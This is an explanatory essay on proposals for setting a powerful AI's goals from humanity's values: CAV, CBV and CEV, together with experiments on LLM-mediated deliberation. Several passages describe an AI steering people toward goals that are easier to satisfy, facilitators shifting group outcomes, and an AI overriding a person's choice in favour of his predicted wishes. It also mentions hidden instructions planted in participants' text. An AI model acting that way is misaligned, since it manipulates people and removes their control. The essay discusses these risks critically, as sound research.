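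A different metric would also break the tie. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) defines one that counts steps between consistent views. Two views are one step apart if no other consistent view keeps everything they have in common. Ann and Bill both believe that fish feel pain, and no other consistent view includes that belief, so they are one step apart. Ann and Carla are also one step apart. Bill and Carla are two steps apart, because (0,0,0) lies between them. Ann's view has a mean distance of 2/3, Bill's and Carla's have 1, and (0,0,0) has 4/3. The machine would choose Ann's view and ban fishing, although two of the three people oppose a ban.

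### Music in the park

The word "average" is also ambiguous. Suppose five neighbours must decide how many hours of loud music a week to allow in a park. Four want none and one wants ten. If the machine minimises the sum of the distances between its answer and each person's preference, it chooses zero, because each added hour moves the answer away from four people and towards only one. If it minimises the sum of the squared distances, it chooses two, the ordinary average, and if it minimises the largest distance, it chooses five.

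Goertzel suggested a "p'th-power average" as one way to average, which raises each distance to the power p before adding them up. A larger p gives more influence to whoever is furthest from the result. With p = 1 the answer is zero hours. For any p above 1, the best number of hours x satisfies x/(10 − x) = (1/4)^(1/(p − 1)). This gives two hours for p = 2 and about 3.3 for p = 3, and the answer approaches five as p grows.

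The choice of p is a moral decision about how much a group should give up for its least satisfied member, though it looks technical. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares minimising total dissatisfaction to utilitarianism, and spreading dissatisfaction evenly to egalitarianism. A programmer who picks p therefore makes part of the choice that machine ethicists make when they pick a moral theory.

The setting also affects whether people can gain by exaggerating. If the musician claims to want fifty hours, the squared-distance answer rises from two hours to ten, while the sum-of-distances answer stays at zero. An accurate brain scan might detect the lie, but a questionnaire probably would not.

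### The other settings

Goertzel listed six "free parameters" that anyone implementing CAV would have to choose. The averaging method is one, and the way of trading off the four criteria is another. The other four are:

- The computational model that measures compactness. As with the fishing ban, a view that is short in one language may be long in another.
- The logical formalism that measures consistency. A strict logic treats any contradiction as a complete failure, while a probabilistic one can treat a mild tension as a small fault.
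- The measure of evidence, which determines, for example, how much weight tradition or personal testimony gets beside an experiment.
- The optimisation algorithm. With only a hundred yes-or-no questions there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers, too many to check one by one, and different search methods may stop at different places.

The machine could also take the metric from the population. In this second-order version, it would look for a compact gobs metric that is similar, on average, to the metrics people use. But the programmers would have to supply a measure of similarity for comparing metrics. Goertzel thought that adding another level would be overkill.

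He suggested choosing the measure of evidence in the same way, but did not discuss a drawback. If most people trust horoscopes, a measure close to their standards will give horoscopes some weight. That would weaken the evidence criterion, which is CAV's main protection against popular mistakes.

Goertzel considered CAV's many settings "a feature not a bug". He intended CAV as a general approach that thoughtful humans or AIs could use to produce a family of goal sets. He expected groups to argue for different settings, but thought every version would at least aim to benefit people broadly. This is more candid than presenting the procedure as neutral, but it means CAV cannot settle disputes by itself. In the park example, the four neighbours would argue for the sum of the distances and the musician for the largest distance, so their disagreement about music would remain.

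CEV at least lets people's extrapolated wishes replace the starting procedure. The second-order version of CAV lets people influence the metric and the measure of evidence, but the weights on the four criteria stay as the builders set them unless somebody runs the process again.

Goertzel claimed that CAV has three of Mijic's five properties: meta-algorithm, factually correct beliefs and preference aggregation. CAV leaves open whether to create a singleton, and he added that builders could even create a group of different AIs by varying the settings. As a weak substitute for the missing reflection, he suggested measuring people's gobses only when they are in a reflective frame of mind, which would leave out what they want in a rage or a manic episode. He conceded that this fell far short of the reflection in CEV.

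### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel thought CEV might happen to produce a gobs that also scored well under CAV, but he saw no guarantee of this. A good shared summary might exist close to what people think now, even if their extrapolated wishes diverged or ended up far away. In support, he mentioned his experiments with PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks), a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. He had repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs step by step, each time replacing one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes he ended up with a set very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to it.

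An example, again not Goertzel's, shows how this can happen. A hospital has five records of a patient's blood type. The first record is A and the other four are B. A program that goes down the list making each record match the one before it will change four records and end with five A's, whereas changing only the first record would have given five B's.

Goertzel's remark is informal, and he did not report how many trials he ran, how large the belief sets were, or how he measured the difference between them. The remark shows at most that step-by-step repair can miss a nearby solution, which is plausible. He acknowledged that his experiments were "not exactly the same thing as CEV".

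The remark also counts against CEV only if the result should be close to people's present views, which is a goal of CAV but not of CEV. Goertzel's experiments better support the objection that the result may depend on the order of the steps, which Yudkowsky had already acknowledged as a possible problem. CAV has a similar weakness, because its search could miss the best gobs.

### Bob Jones and the Martians

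Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, compared CEV and CAV using the example of a man called Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. CEV would leave the desire out of Bob's contribution because he aspires to nonviolence. CAV would also leave it out, because the desire is presumably uncommon and does not belong in the most compact and consistent model of human values, since "do not kill" is shorter than "do not kill, except Martians".

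When only a lone eccentric holds the hatred, both methods give the answer most readers would want, but they can give different answers when it is common. Suppose 70% of people want to kill all Martians and feel no qualms about it, but would be ashamed of this after another fifty years of growing up. CEV would drop the wish, while CAV would probably keep it because it would be close to what most people want. The evidence criterion would help only if the hatred rested on a false belief, for example that Martians poison wells.

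It is harder to predict what CAV would do if most people were like Bob, hating Martians and wishing they did not. They also want to be nonviolent, so to be consistent the machine would have to drop either the hatred or the rule against violence without exceptions. A rule without exceptions is more compact, but one with an exception for Martians might be closer to how people feel, so the outcome would depend on the weights given to compactness and closeness.

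In 2010, Goertzel acknowledged that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He accepted this drawback because he did not want a machine to do people's growing up for them.

### Objections from readers

In the comments on Goertzel's post, a reader named Terren pointed out that CAV was almost surely not provably Friendly, and that proof was Yudkowsky's main concern. Goertzel agreed and added a note to the post. He replied that CEV might not be provably Friendly either, and that it was hard to tell, because nobody had formalised CEV or Friendliness even as far as CAV, "and that's not too far". The comparison is fair, but the lack of a proof for CEV does not make CAV any safer.

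Ed Porter thought that a minority's strong desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, and that CAV needed a way to represent this. David Hart, who worked with Goertzel on the open-source AI project OpenCog, guessed that Goertzel would include one in a later version, since OpenCog already assigned degrees of importance to items of knowledge.

Adding importance could change the answer greatly. With the sum of the distances, the park gets no music however much the musician cares. If the machine multiplies his distance by five because music is his livelihood, the answer jumps from zero hours to ten, because he now counts for more than the other four together. If it multiplies by exactly four, every answer from zero to ten ties. Choosing the multiplier would require comparing how strongly different people feel, and CEV had no scale for this either.

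Porter also wanted to preserve a healthy variety of goals and beliefs. Compactness could work against this, since fifty local festivals take longer to describe than one. However, a rule like "let each town hold its own festival" is also short, so a compact gobs could protect variety by including such rules. Hart thought only experiments could settle the matter. Goertzel replied that Porter's points were important but belonged in a longer write-up, and that the details would depend on the technology available at the time.

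Goertzel had written that full-scale CAV might become possible once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery. Tim Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before scanners good enough to read people's goals. Goertzel answered that an AI that generally wanted to please people might invent the scanners itself and then apply CAV. Tyler objected that this assumed the problem was already solved, since the first AI would already need good goals. Goertzel conceded that building a reasonably benevolent AI the first time was the hard part, and said he was writing a book about it.

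By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt had suggested the more practical method of asking people questions and recording their ethical reactions to real and hypothetical situations. This needs no new technology. But what people say can differ from what they want, and as the musician's case suggests, some would have a reason to exaggerate.

Porter doubted that whoever controlled powerful AI would ever hand it over to the public will, and he wanted society to get better at making collective decisions first. Goertzel thought that a powerful AI using CAV could find something valuable even with people as they were. He argued that human gobses are "actually pretty damn similar" compared with all the possible ones. If he is right, a summary of human views is unlikely to be very alien to humans. But people fight wars over differences that are tiny on this scale, so this similarity does not show that they would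 accept the same summary.

### What Goertzel did next

Two days after the CAV post, Goertzel published *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010). The post discusses how to predict whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a human's or greater, will do good once it has its goals. He modelled the AI as a system S in an environment E, where the next state of each depends on the current state of both. A function G scores a stretch of the environment's history, and a set of constraints C limits what may happen. CAV was one candidate for the goal that G represents. Goertzel did not explain how to turn a gobs (a set of goals and beliefs) into a numerical score.

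He then proposed a "Simple Optimization Machine", or SOMA, which tries both to maximise G within the constraints and to make it simple to estimate, from the available scientific observations, how well it will do so. Suppose the AI can choose between two plans for ending a disease. One is slightly more effective, but nobody can predict its side effects. The other is slightly less effective, but a well-educated person can follow the reasoning that shows it will work. SOMA might choose the second plan, depending on the weight it gives to simplicity. Builders could also require that the AI's reasoning never become too complicated for such a person to follow.

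Yudkowsky complained in the comments that Goertzel had been "arguing against a bit of a strawman" in his description of provably Friendly AI. He explained that a Friendliness proof would concern only what happens inside the computer. It would show that the AI keeps trying to maximise its goal function, given its beliefs, even as it modifies itself, but not that the physical world turns out well. Goertzel rewrote the passage to distinguish "internally" from "physically" Friendly AI. As an extreme example, he suggested that aliens might destroy any planet that produced a being with an IQ over 1000, so an AI with a flawless internal proof could still bring about a disaster. The exchange also clarifies Terren's objection, because even the proof Yudkowsky hoped for would not have shown that CEV or CAV was a good goal.

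Later that month, in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), Goertzel proposed a design for keeping an AI's goals stable while it improves itself. A separate component, the Goal Evaluator, scores possible futures, and the rest of the AI looks for programs that will score well. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel suggested that the Goal Evaluator could use CAV, so that the goals would change as people changed. But contact with the AI would also change people, and he expected such a system to drift unpredictably away from today's human goals. The AI might even steer people towards goals that are easier to satisfy, as Yudkowsky had feared. Goertzel was still working on goal stability in December 2024, when he published *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal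 Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*.

CAV's main selling point was that researchers could experiment with it, but neither Goertzel nor anyone else seems to have published a prototype. Goertzel had written that researchers could build one with existing tools, using agents on OpenCog or even simple agents whose goals and beliefs were logical formulas. He warned that the results might not carry over to humans, but expected to learn something about the process. LessWrong's entry on CAV mentions prototyping only as an intention, and in 2012 Goertzel and Pitt were still writing about how to put CAV into practice.

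By then Goertzel and Pitt also thought the name misled people. Readers took CAV to mean the average of different views, which Goertzel said he had never intended. The mistake is understandable, since one of his four criteria is an average and the others only adjust it. He and Pitt proposed "blended" in place of "aggregated", along with giving people a larger role in working out the result.

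## Coherent blended volition: people work out the shared view themselves

In coherent blended volition (CBV), as Goertzel and Pitt described it, people with opposing views talk until they reach a view that all of them can accept, and the builders of an AI use that view to set its goals. CAV instead gives people's goals and beliefs to an optimisation program. CBV needs no formula for how far apart two people's values are, because the people judge for themselves whether the result is close enough.

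The word "blend" comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people form new concepts. A conceptual blend keeps a few important features of several ideas, leaves out the rest, and has a character of its own. A houseboat, for example, combines the living quarters of a house with a boat's ability to float, and leaves out the foundations and the cargo hold. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to blend moral and political views in a similar way.

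### Blending and averaging

Suppose a village church rings its bell every hour, day and night, as it has for two hundred years. Newcomers with small children want the bell silent, and the older residents want to keep all 24 rings. The average of 0 and 24 rings a day is 12, so the bell could ring every two hours. It would still wake the children at midnight, two, four and six, and the older residents would lose their hourly bell.

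If the two sides talk, they may find out why they disagree. The newcomers mind the ringing only at night. The older residents like to hear the hours while they work, and they worry that the newcomers will let the village's customs die. The two sides might agree that the bell will ring every hour from eight in the morning to nine in the evening, and that the newcomers' children will learn to ring it by hand on feast days. That makes 14 rings a day, more than the average would have allowed, and none of them at night. Neither side had asked for the ringing lessons. A program that knew only the two demands could not have found this answer, because it depends on the reasons behind them.

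The bell is an easy case because the two sides care about different hours. If some newcomers work at night and sleep during the day, there may be nothing to blend, and the village will have to compromise.

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that, for a blend that people must live with, "everybody has to agree that enough of the essence of their own view" survives. This is CBV's acceptance condition, and it replaces CAV's measure of average similarity. Earlier in the paper, they asked only that the parties agree "to some extent". The LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Blended Volition* takes the strict reading, on which every person has to agree, so one person can block the result. On the weaker reading, somebody has to decide how many refusals are too many.

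Goertzel and Pitt still wanted the result to be compact and harmonious, but CBV has no counterpart to CAV's evidence criterion. If every participant believes that a herbal tea cures malaria, they can all accept a blend that includes the tea. To avoid shared mistakes, they rely on the chance that someone in the discussion knows better.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a long process of this kind might involve much of the extrapolation that CEV calls for. People who talk for months learn facts, hear arguments and sometimes come to regret what they wanted before. They do this themselves, only as fast and as deeply as people can, so the result will fall well short of fifty years of growing up.

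### Getting opponents to talk

Some of the proposed methods only collect opinions. In 2007 the New Zealand Police invited the public to help write a new Policing Act on a wiki, before parliament received a draft. Goertzel and Pitt thought similar software could gather values for an AI. Marketing departments used programs that analyzed large numbers of online comments to estimate how people felt about a decision, and researchers could use such programs to track reactions to the news.

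These methods need few resources, but they do nothing to reconcile people, and Goertzel and Pitt thought the Internet of 2012 often drove people apart. People mostly talked to others who shared their interests, in messages too short to explain anything, and search engines showed them results that matched their existing preferences. On YouTube, for example, listeners commented under rock videos that classical music or jazz was better. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people who would not normally meet to have long exchanges about difficult subjects, including their feelings.

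Their main model was a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* (2004). They credited it with helping to end apartheid in South Africa peacefully. In this method, opponents work together to describe possible futures in great detail. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness, who refuses blood transfusions, and an emergency surgeon disagree about what an AI doctor should do when a patient refuses treatment. They might imagine a hospital in 2040 and follow one patient through it hour by hour, including what the AI does when she loses consciousness and what her family hears the next day.

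Working on such a story together can build trust, and people find it harder to rely on slogans when they have to decide what happens to a particular patient. Goertzel and Pitt also expected blends that nobody would have thought of alone. For example, the Witness and the surgeon might agree that the machine should ask all patients about transfusions while they are well, and treat their answers as binding.

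South Africa is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. Strikes, sanctions and years of formal negotiation also helped to end apartheid, and Goertzel and Pitt did not try to separate the effect of the scenarios from these. Both sides had good reason to fear a civil war, and people arguing about the goals of a future AI may not feel similar pressure to agree.

Goertzel and Pitt also had some hope for ordinary mailing lists and blog comments, if a good moderator, who could be an AI, removes insults and makes it safe to speak openly. They also considered the Delphi method, which forecasters and policy makers use. A panel of anonymous experts submits its views, and a facilitator summarises them and picks out the conflicts for the next round. They suggested that a very intelligent AI could facilitate a far larger panel and deliberately choose people who disagree.

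The methods are hard to combine. Kahane's relies on the bonds people form when they meet in a room, whereas Delphi keeps its participants anonymous. Delphi also consults experts, but the acceptance condition applies to everybody, so the rest of the population would still have to approve what the experts produced.

### Better odds and an easier task

CBV belongs to the sixth of the nine suggestions in Goertzel and Pitt's paper. Others include teaching an AI ethics in stages, keeping people closely involved while it improves itself, and creating several AIs that can correct one another. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI, partly because a proof would need great advances in mathematics. They meant each suggestion to improve the odds, though they thought it impossible to estimate by how much. A flawed blend could therefore still be worth having if it was better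 than the goals the AI would otherwise have had.

They also claimed that CBV would be easier to achieve than CEV. They wrote that technology for deep discussion would be difficult to build, but "significantly easier" than software that extrapolates people's wishes, and likely to arrive sooner. So far they have been right, at least about the software. Researchers have built several systems that help people deliberate, but nobody has built one that predicts what humanity would want after decades of reflection.

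However, the claim compares a tool with a finished result. Software can let people talk without making them agree, and the talking may be the slow part. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) concerns systems that help groups find common ground, and its introduction describes a case that resembles CBV in one respect, that the public helped set the aims of an algorithm. In the early 2000s, people objected that the American system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, experts, patients and advocates settled on an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years and covered only one medical decision in one country.

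The number of people is a further obstacle. If people met in groups of five, and each group sent one member to the next round with its blend, eight billion people would need only 15 rounds. But four out of five people would drop out after the first round, having agreed only to their own group's blend, so they would all have to approve the final version.

Goertzel and Pitt knew they were short of time, since the blend had to be ready before the first powerful AI. Yet they wanted an AI of "vast intelligence" to run the Delphi panels. This raises the problem Tim Tyler had found in CAV, that the first such AI already needs good goals. Simpler programs could moderate the panels until then, if there is time before a powerful AI arrives. A LessWrong user who posted a link to Goertzel and Pitt's paper doubted that their approach would work in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable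 than humans very quickly.

### Negotiation as a model for ethics

Three years later, John Gray Cox of the College of the Atlantic also set out to improve the odds of friendly AGI. His paper, *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox 2015), did not mention CBV, but it supplied much of the practical advice on reaching agreement that Goertzel and Pitt had left out. Cox thought philosophers usually treat ethics as something one person can work out alone from a principle. He preferred to treat it as negotiation, in which nobody can know the result beforehand.

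Cox illustrated the difference with a class taught by the philosopher Michael Sandel at Harvard. Four patients will die unless each gets a new organ, and a fifth is healthy but unconscious. Sandel asks whether a doctor should kill the healthy patient to save the others. One student suggested taking the organs from one of the four dying patients to save the other three. Sandel replied that this was interesting but spoiled the philosophical point. Cox thought teachers should encourage this kind of thinking, because the student had looked for a new option. But the student's plan still kills somebody without asking him, so the people affected may not all accept a new option.

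Cox drew methods from research on conflict resolution, including the handbook *Getting to Yes*. It recommends looking for the interests behind people's stated positions, inventing options that benefit both sides, judging those options by standards neither side controls, and dealing with personal hostility separately from the issue in dispute. The villagers did the first two when they settled the argument about the bell.

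Cox also proposed replacing the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule": treat others as they would have you treat them. A grandparent following it would ask a child which presents the child wants, instead of giving the ones she would like herself, as the Golden Rule suggests. Since nobody can satisfy everyone when wishes conflict, Cox treated the rule as advice about what kind of agreement to look for.

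In CBV, people negotiate with one another, and an AI at most moderates. Cox wanted the AI to learn to negotiate and to use that skill with people. He expected it to look for solutions that served both sides and to take people seriously as partners. He conceded that it might still become hostile, and that a skilled negotiator can have bad aims.

Cox ended with a draft law for the United States. Anyone applying for federal money to develop AI would have to describe the values they were designing into the system and how the research might affect the chances of friendly and wise AI. They would report afterwards on whether they had been right. At least 1% of the federal money for AI research would go to studying its ethical side. The draft leaves "friendly" and "wiser" undefined because Cox thought defining them was part of the research.

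### When somebody refuses

Suppose a widow in the village refuses the agreement about the bell because she has listened for its three o'clock ring every night since her husband died. If everyone must agree, the bell will keep waking the children. If the others go ahead without her, they drop the requirement that everyone agree. They could visit her every evening until she gives in, but then her agreement would not show that the blend kept enough of her view. They could also keep looking for a better blend, such as one that gives her a bedroom clock that chimes at three.

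With all of humanity involved, somebody will always refuse. If only one person in a million rejected a blend, there would be 8,000 refusals among eight billion people. Goertzel and Pitt gave no rule for handling refusals. They accepted that people sometimes have to agree to disagree, and hoped that opponents would at least learn where their values differed. But that would not settle which goals to give an AI.

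One solution is to ask for less agreement. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that people can share a goal structure without agreeing on every issue, since different preferences often don't conflict. An AI's goals could let each village decide about its own church bells. This works less well for whether people may farm animals, because letting each country decide gives those who see nothing wrong with it most of what they want. *Brief Notes* also warns that consensus may be impossible without adequate resources. If two villages share a well that holds enough water for only one, they cannot simply agree to differ.

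A unanimous agreement can also be wrong. Everyone in a village might agree to dump its rubbish in the river because the people downstream are not at the meeting. Cox recognised this and advised negotiators to consider people, other creatures and moral principles that nobody present represents, but CBV does not specify who should speak for them.

### Merit and bargaining power

What people will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the church owns the bell and will keep ringing it every hour unless there is an agreement. The newcomers gain from any reduction, so they may settle for silence between midnight and five. Now suppose a court will silence the bell altogether unless the village agrees. The older residents may settle for a single ring at noon. The agreements are very different, even though the people and their reasons are the same in both cases and everybody accepts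 the result.

Cox raised the problem of power with a story from Thucydides. The Athenians demanded that the small island of Melos surrender, and their only reason was that the strong take what they can. Standards that neither side controls can help the weaker party, where they exist. In the village, a doctor's advice about children's sleep might count for more than who owns the tower. Delphi's anonymity could also help, because the panel would not know which proposal came from the landowner. Goertzel and Pitt did not discuss bargaining power, although the strongest parties to a discussion about the goals of AI may be the companies and governments building it.

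Groups can also agree on a bad answer when nobody has a reason to bargain. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could find the best one only by sharing those facts. Everyone earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate. Only 15 of the 46 groups without help (32.6%) did so.

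The other groups had help from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that had not been given the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be settling too early. In half of these groups it messaged everyone together, and in the other half it messaged each member privately. Both versions brought 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) to the right answer. The test required a unanimous vote, and groups with help were more likely to reach one, so part of the gain may have come from more agreement.

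This supports Goertzel and Pitt's idea that a good moderator improves a discussion. But 20 of the 46 groups in each version still failed. The experimenters had also set the right answer in advance, whereas people who disagree about an AI's goals have no such answer to check against.

### Experiments with machine mediators

The experiments on machine-assisted deliberation test some of the assumptions behind CBV, but none tested CBV as Goertzel and Pitt defined it. They used small groups and short sessions, nobody could veto the result, and no group was deciding on a whole set of values for a powerful AI.

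The largest study is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, with 5,734 people in Britain. Their "Habermas Machine" is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Typically, five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predictions and selects the statements to show the group. The participants rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner in private, and the machine then writes a revised version.

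In 75 groups of six, a randomly chosen member acted as mediator, writing group statements, and could earn a bonus for each one the group preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In the other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two times in three.

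The process also moved people toward agreement. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Tessler and colleagues compared this with 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and those groups did not converge. Reading opposing views was not enough to produce agreement, though these people did not talk to one another either. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

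Dissenters made up 29% of the groups that disagreed, on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is closer to a blend than a majority vote would be. But Tessler and colleagues noted that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if the statement does not match their own view. The machine also did not check facts, so ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement. CBV has the same weakness without an evidence criterion.

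Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found less benefit when groups had to divide money. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to split $7,200 in real donations among charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. The larger experiment compared groups with no facilitator, groups with a language model that summarised the discussion, and groups with one that looked for problems such as low engagement or hasty agreement. The language models did not significantly increase agreement. They may be better at helping people pool facts than at helping them reconcile their priorities, although five minutes is very little time to change anyone's priorities.

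Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, but measured participation did not improve. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes how, in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI and vote on them. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting principles. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles.

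This is close to Goertzel and Pitt's idea of gathering values online, and it put ordinary people's principles into a working model. But people voted and did not have to reconcile their views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the majority's principles would govern the model even for users who had rejected them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public should keep testing, criticising and revising an AI's principles. That would give people who were outvoted another chance to object, but the proposal does not require their consent.

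### People or a machine

Goertzel and Pitt thought that people would probably define their collective values better by working together than by relying on an optimisation program. One good reason is that people can correct mistakes about themselves. If a program's model of the widow wrongly lists religion as her reason for wanting to hear the bell, the program may offer her a recording of hymns, a mistake she could prevent by explaining her real reason in a discussion.

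The Habermas Machine falls between the two approaches, because it drafts the statements and people choose among them and criticise them. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, the simulated election, in which the machine predicts how each person would vote, contributed most to its success. So a program can already make some useful predictions about what people will accept. This is much easier than predicting what they would want after decades of reflection, because each participant has just written down her opinion and can reject the statement a few minutes later.

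A mediator like this brings back some of the settings that CAV had. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that an earlier version of the system could count everyone equally or consider only the person who disagreed most. Builders can still change the voting rule to give a minority more weight, and participants may never learn which rule shaped the statement they see.

People can also try to influence the machine directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a deliberation system that uses a language model to screen participants' opinions for hidden instructions to the AI. The system's rules also forbid participants to mention AI. This makes manipulation harder, but it also prevents participants from objecting to a machine mediator.

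A more basic objection is that a machine trained to produce agreement may damage the discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a comment on the Habermas Machine, recommends that AI support the human relationships in democratic life. Goertzel and Pitt would probably agree, since Kahane's method depends on such relationships. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, however, wrote only to the machine.

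The steering that Parisi and colleagues found is a more serious problem for CBV, because CBV's only test of a good result is whether people accept it. A facilitator can change what people accept even as they come to trust it more. A 5.5-point shift in a donation is small, but a far more capable facilitator might move people much further. An AI that moderates everyone's discussions would have ample opportunity to make people easier to satisfy, as Yudkowsky had feared.

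The best protection might be to limit the machine to small tasks, such as summarising and inviting quiet people to speak, and to let people write the blend. But that takes a lot of time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that faster mediators do not reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion changes. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Goertzel and Pitt had suggested something similar for political decisions, with an AI that relies on profiles of people's beliefs and consults them directly when an issue is contentious. If the AI relied mostly on the profiles, people would mainly be supplying data for a machine to reconcile, as they do in CAV.

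## Present wishes or improved wishes

CEV would act on wishes people do not yet have. Goertzel wanted an AI to work from people's current goals and beliefs. To explain why, he retold Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve, replacing the murder with a wedding.

### Fred and Susie

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Fred decides to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI examines his mind, as in the murder example, and finds that he believes sex appeal is never a proper reason to marry, that he hopes to outgrow lust, and that he really wants Susie because she reminds him of his mother. When the AI models a Fred who is less attracted to his mother, he rejects the marriage and is disgusted with his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning about the murder, marrying Susie is not part of Fred's volition.

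Most readers are glad when the AI overrules a murderer, but this may be because they dislike murder, not because they trust the procedure. Few would be glad to see it overrule a bridegroom. Goertzel wrote that he would be "extremely wary" of a being that extrapolated his volition in this way and then told him, "But it's what you really want, you just don't know it." He supposed, without citing a survey, that most people would feel the same.

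The story is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's use of the word "volition" than to CEV as a whole. CEV acts only where the extrapolated wishes of a great many people agree, and billions of people are unlikely to hold a firm view on Fred's marriage. Yudkowsky also hoped that the AI would set a few simple background rules, perhaps that people no longer grow weaker and sicker with age, and leave the details of individual lives alone. But this was his guess about what people would choose, and he did not build it into the starting procedure, so Fred's freedom to marry would depend on humanity's extrapolated wishes.

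### Many possible Freds

Goertzel also doubted that there is a single improved Fred to consult. Fred's future depends on what happens to him and on changes in his own mind, which can be chaotic, so a small difference now may become a large one later. Suppose the AI models 100 future Freds. Fifty-five of them mildly regret marrying Susie and rate the marriage at −2, while the other 45 are delighted and rate it at +10. If the AI goes by the majority, it will conclude that Fred does not want to marry her, but if it averages the ratings, it will conclude that he does, because the mean is +3.4.

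Yudkowsky's answer was that when Fred's possible futures differ so much, the AI should wait for Fred to make the choice himself. An AI this cautious can settle fewer questions, and it may be least helpful on the most divisive ones.

Goertzel added that the present Fred might not regard any of these future Freds as himself. Yudkowsky had wondered the same about his hunter-gatherer, who would have to reject many of his people's beliefs before he could say anything useful about an AI's code. Yudkowsky's remedy was to give distant wishes less influence, but this was one of the rules he moved out of the starting procedure, so it might not protect Fred at first.

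### Growing up unaided

Goertzel's deepest objection would apply even if the AI predicted Fred perfectly. He thought that people become who they are partly by outgrowing their illusions and inconsistencies, so Fred should find out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out and arranges Fred's world accordingly, Fred loses part of what makes him human. Goertzel also suspected that a mind with all its irrationalities resolved, including the unconscious ones, might no longer feel human. He wanted the AI's goals to summarise humanity and then change as humanity changed.

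Samantha Atkins had made a similar objection in 2004, when she asked Yudkowsky why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving an alien gift that fixed its problems. He replied that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up". He expected it to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity. He thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they needed to invent their own philosophies. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated ones, until they could simply vote.

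The two men therefore agreed that people should do their own growing up. Yudkowsky could add that CEV takes this wish into account along with all the others. If people want to learn from their own mistakes, and would still want to after reflection, the AI has a reason to let Fred marry Susie and find out for himself.

However, this protection depends on how accurately the AI models Fred. If the AI wrongly predicts that a wiser Fred would care little about independence, it may interfere, and his protests might not stop it. Yudkowsky gave a person's immediate decision some weight, but a prediction that the person's future self would be horrified could outweigh it. Under CAV, Fred's protest would count as one of the present wishes that the machine has to summarise, but there would be billions of others, so CAV does not guarantee his freedom either.

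### Archimedes and his machine

Fred's mistake about Susie would mostly hurt the two of them, but when a whole society takes centuries to outgrow a mistake, the delay harms other people. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of ancient Greece's moral code. The mind would have gone on accepting slavery, as the Greeks did, long after people had changed their views, and with enough power it could have imposed that code on everyone.

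They expect later civilisations to find fault with present-day ethics too. People may come to regard compulsory schooling, or letting children leave school at 18, as child abuse. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2004, when he wrote that the AI should look far enough ahead to find the moment when people realise, with horror, that some ordinary practice is a crime.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not think Archimedes could have solved the problem by making the mind's values change at random, because a new moral idea is occasionally good but most random changes would be foolish or meaningless. They ask what strategy we would want him to follow if we could not tell him which of his beliefs were wrong. They argue that he should not simply write down an improved version of Greek ethics, and that we should not simply write down an improved version of ours.

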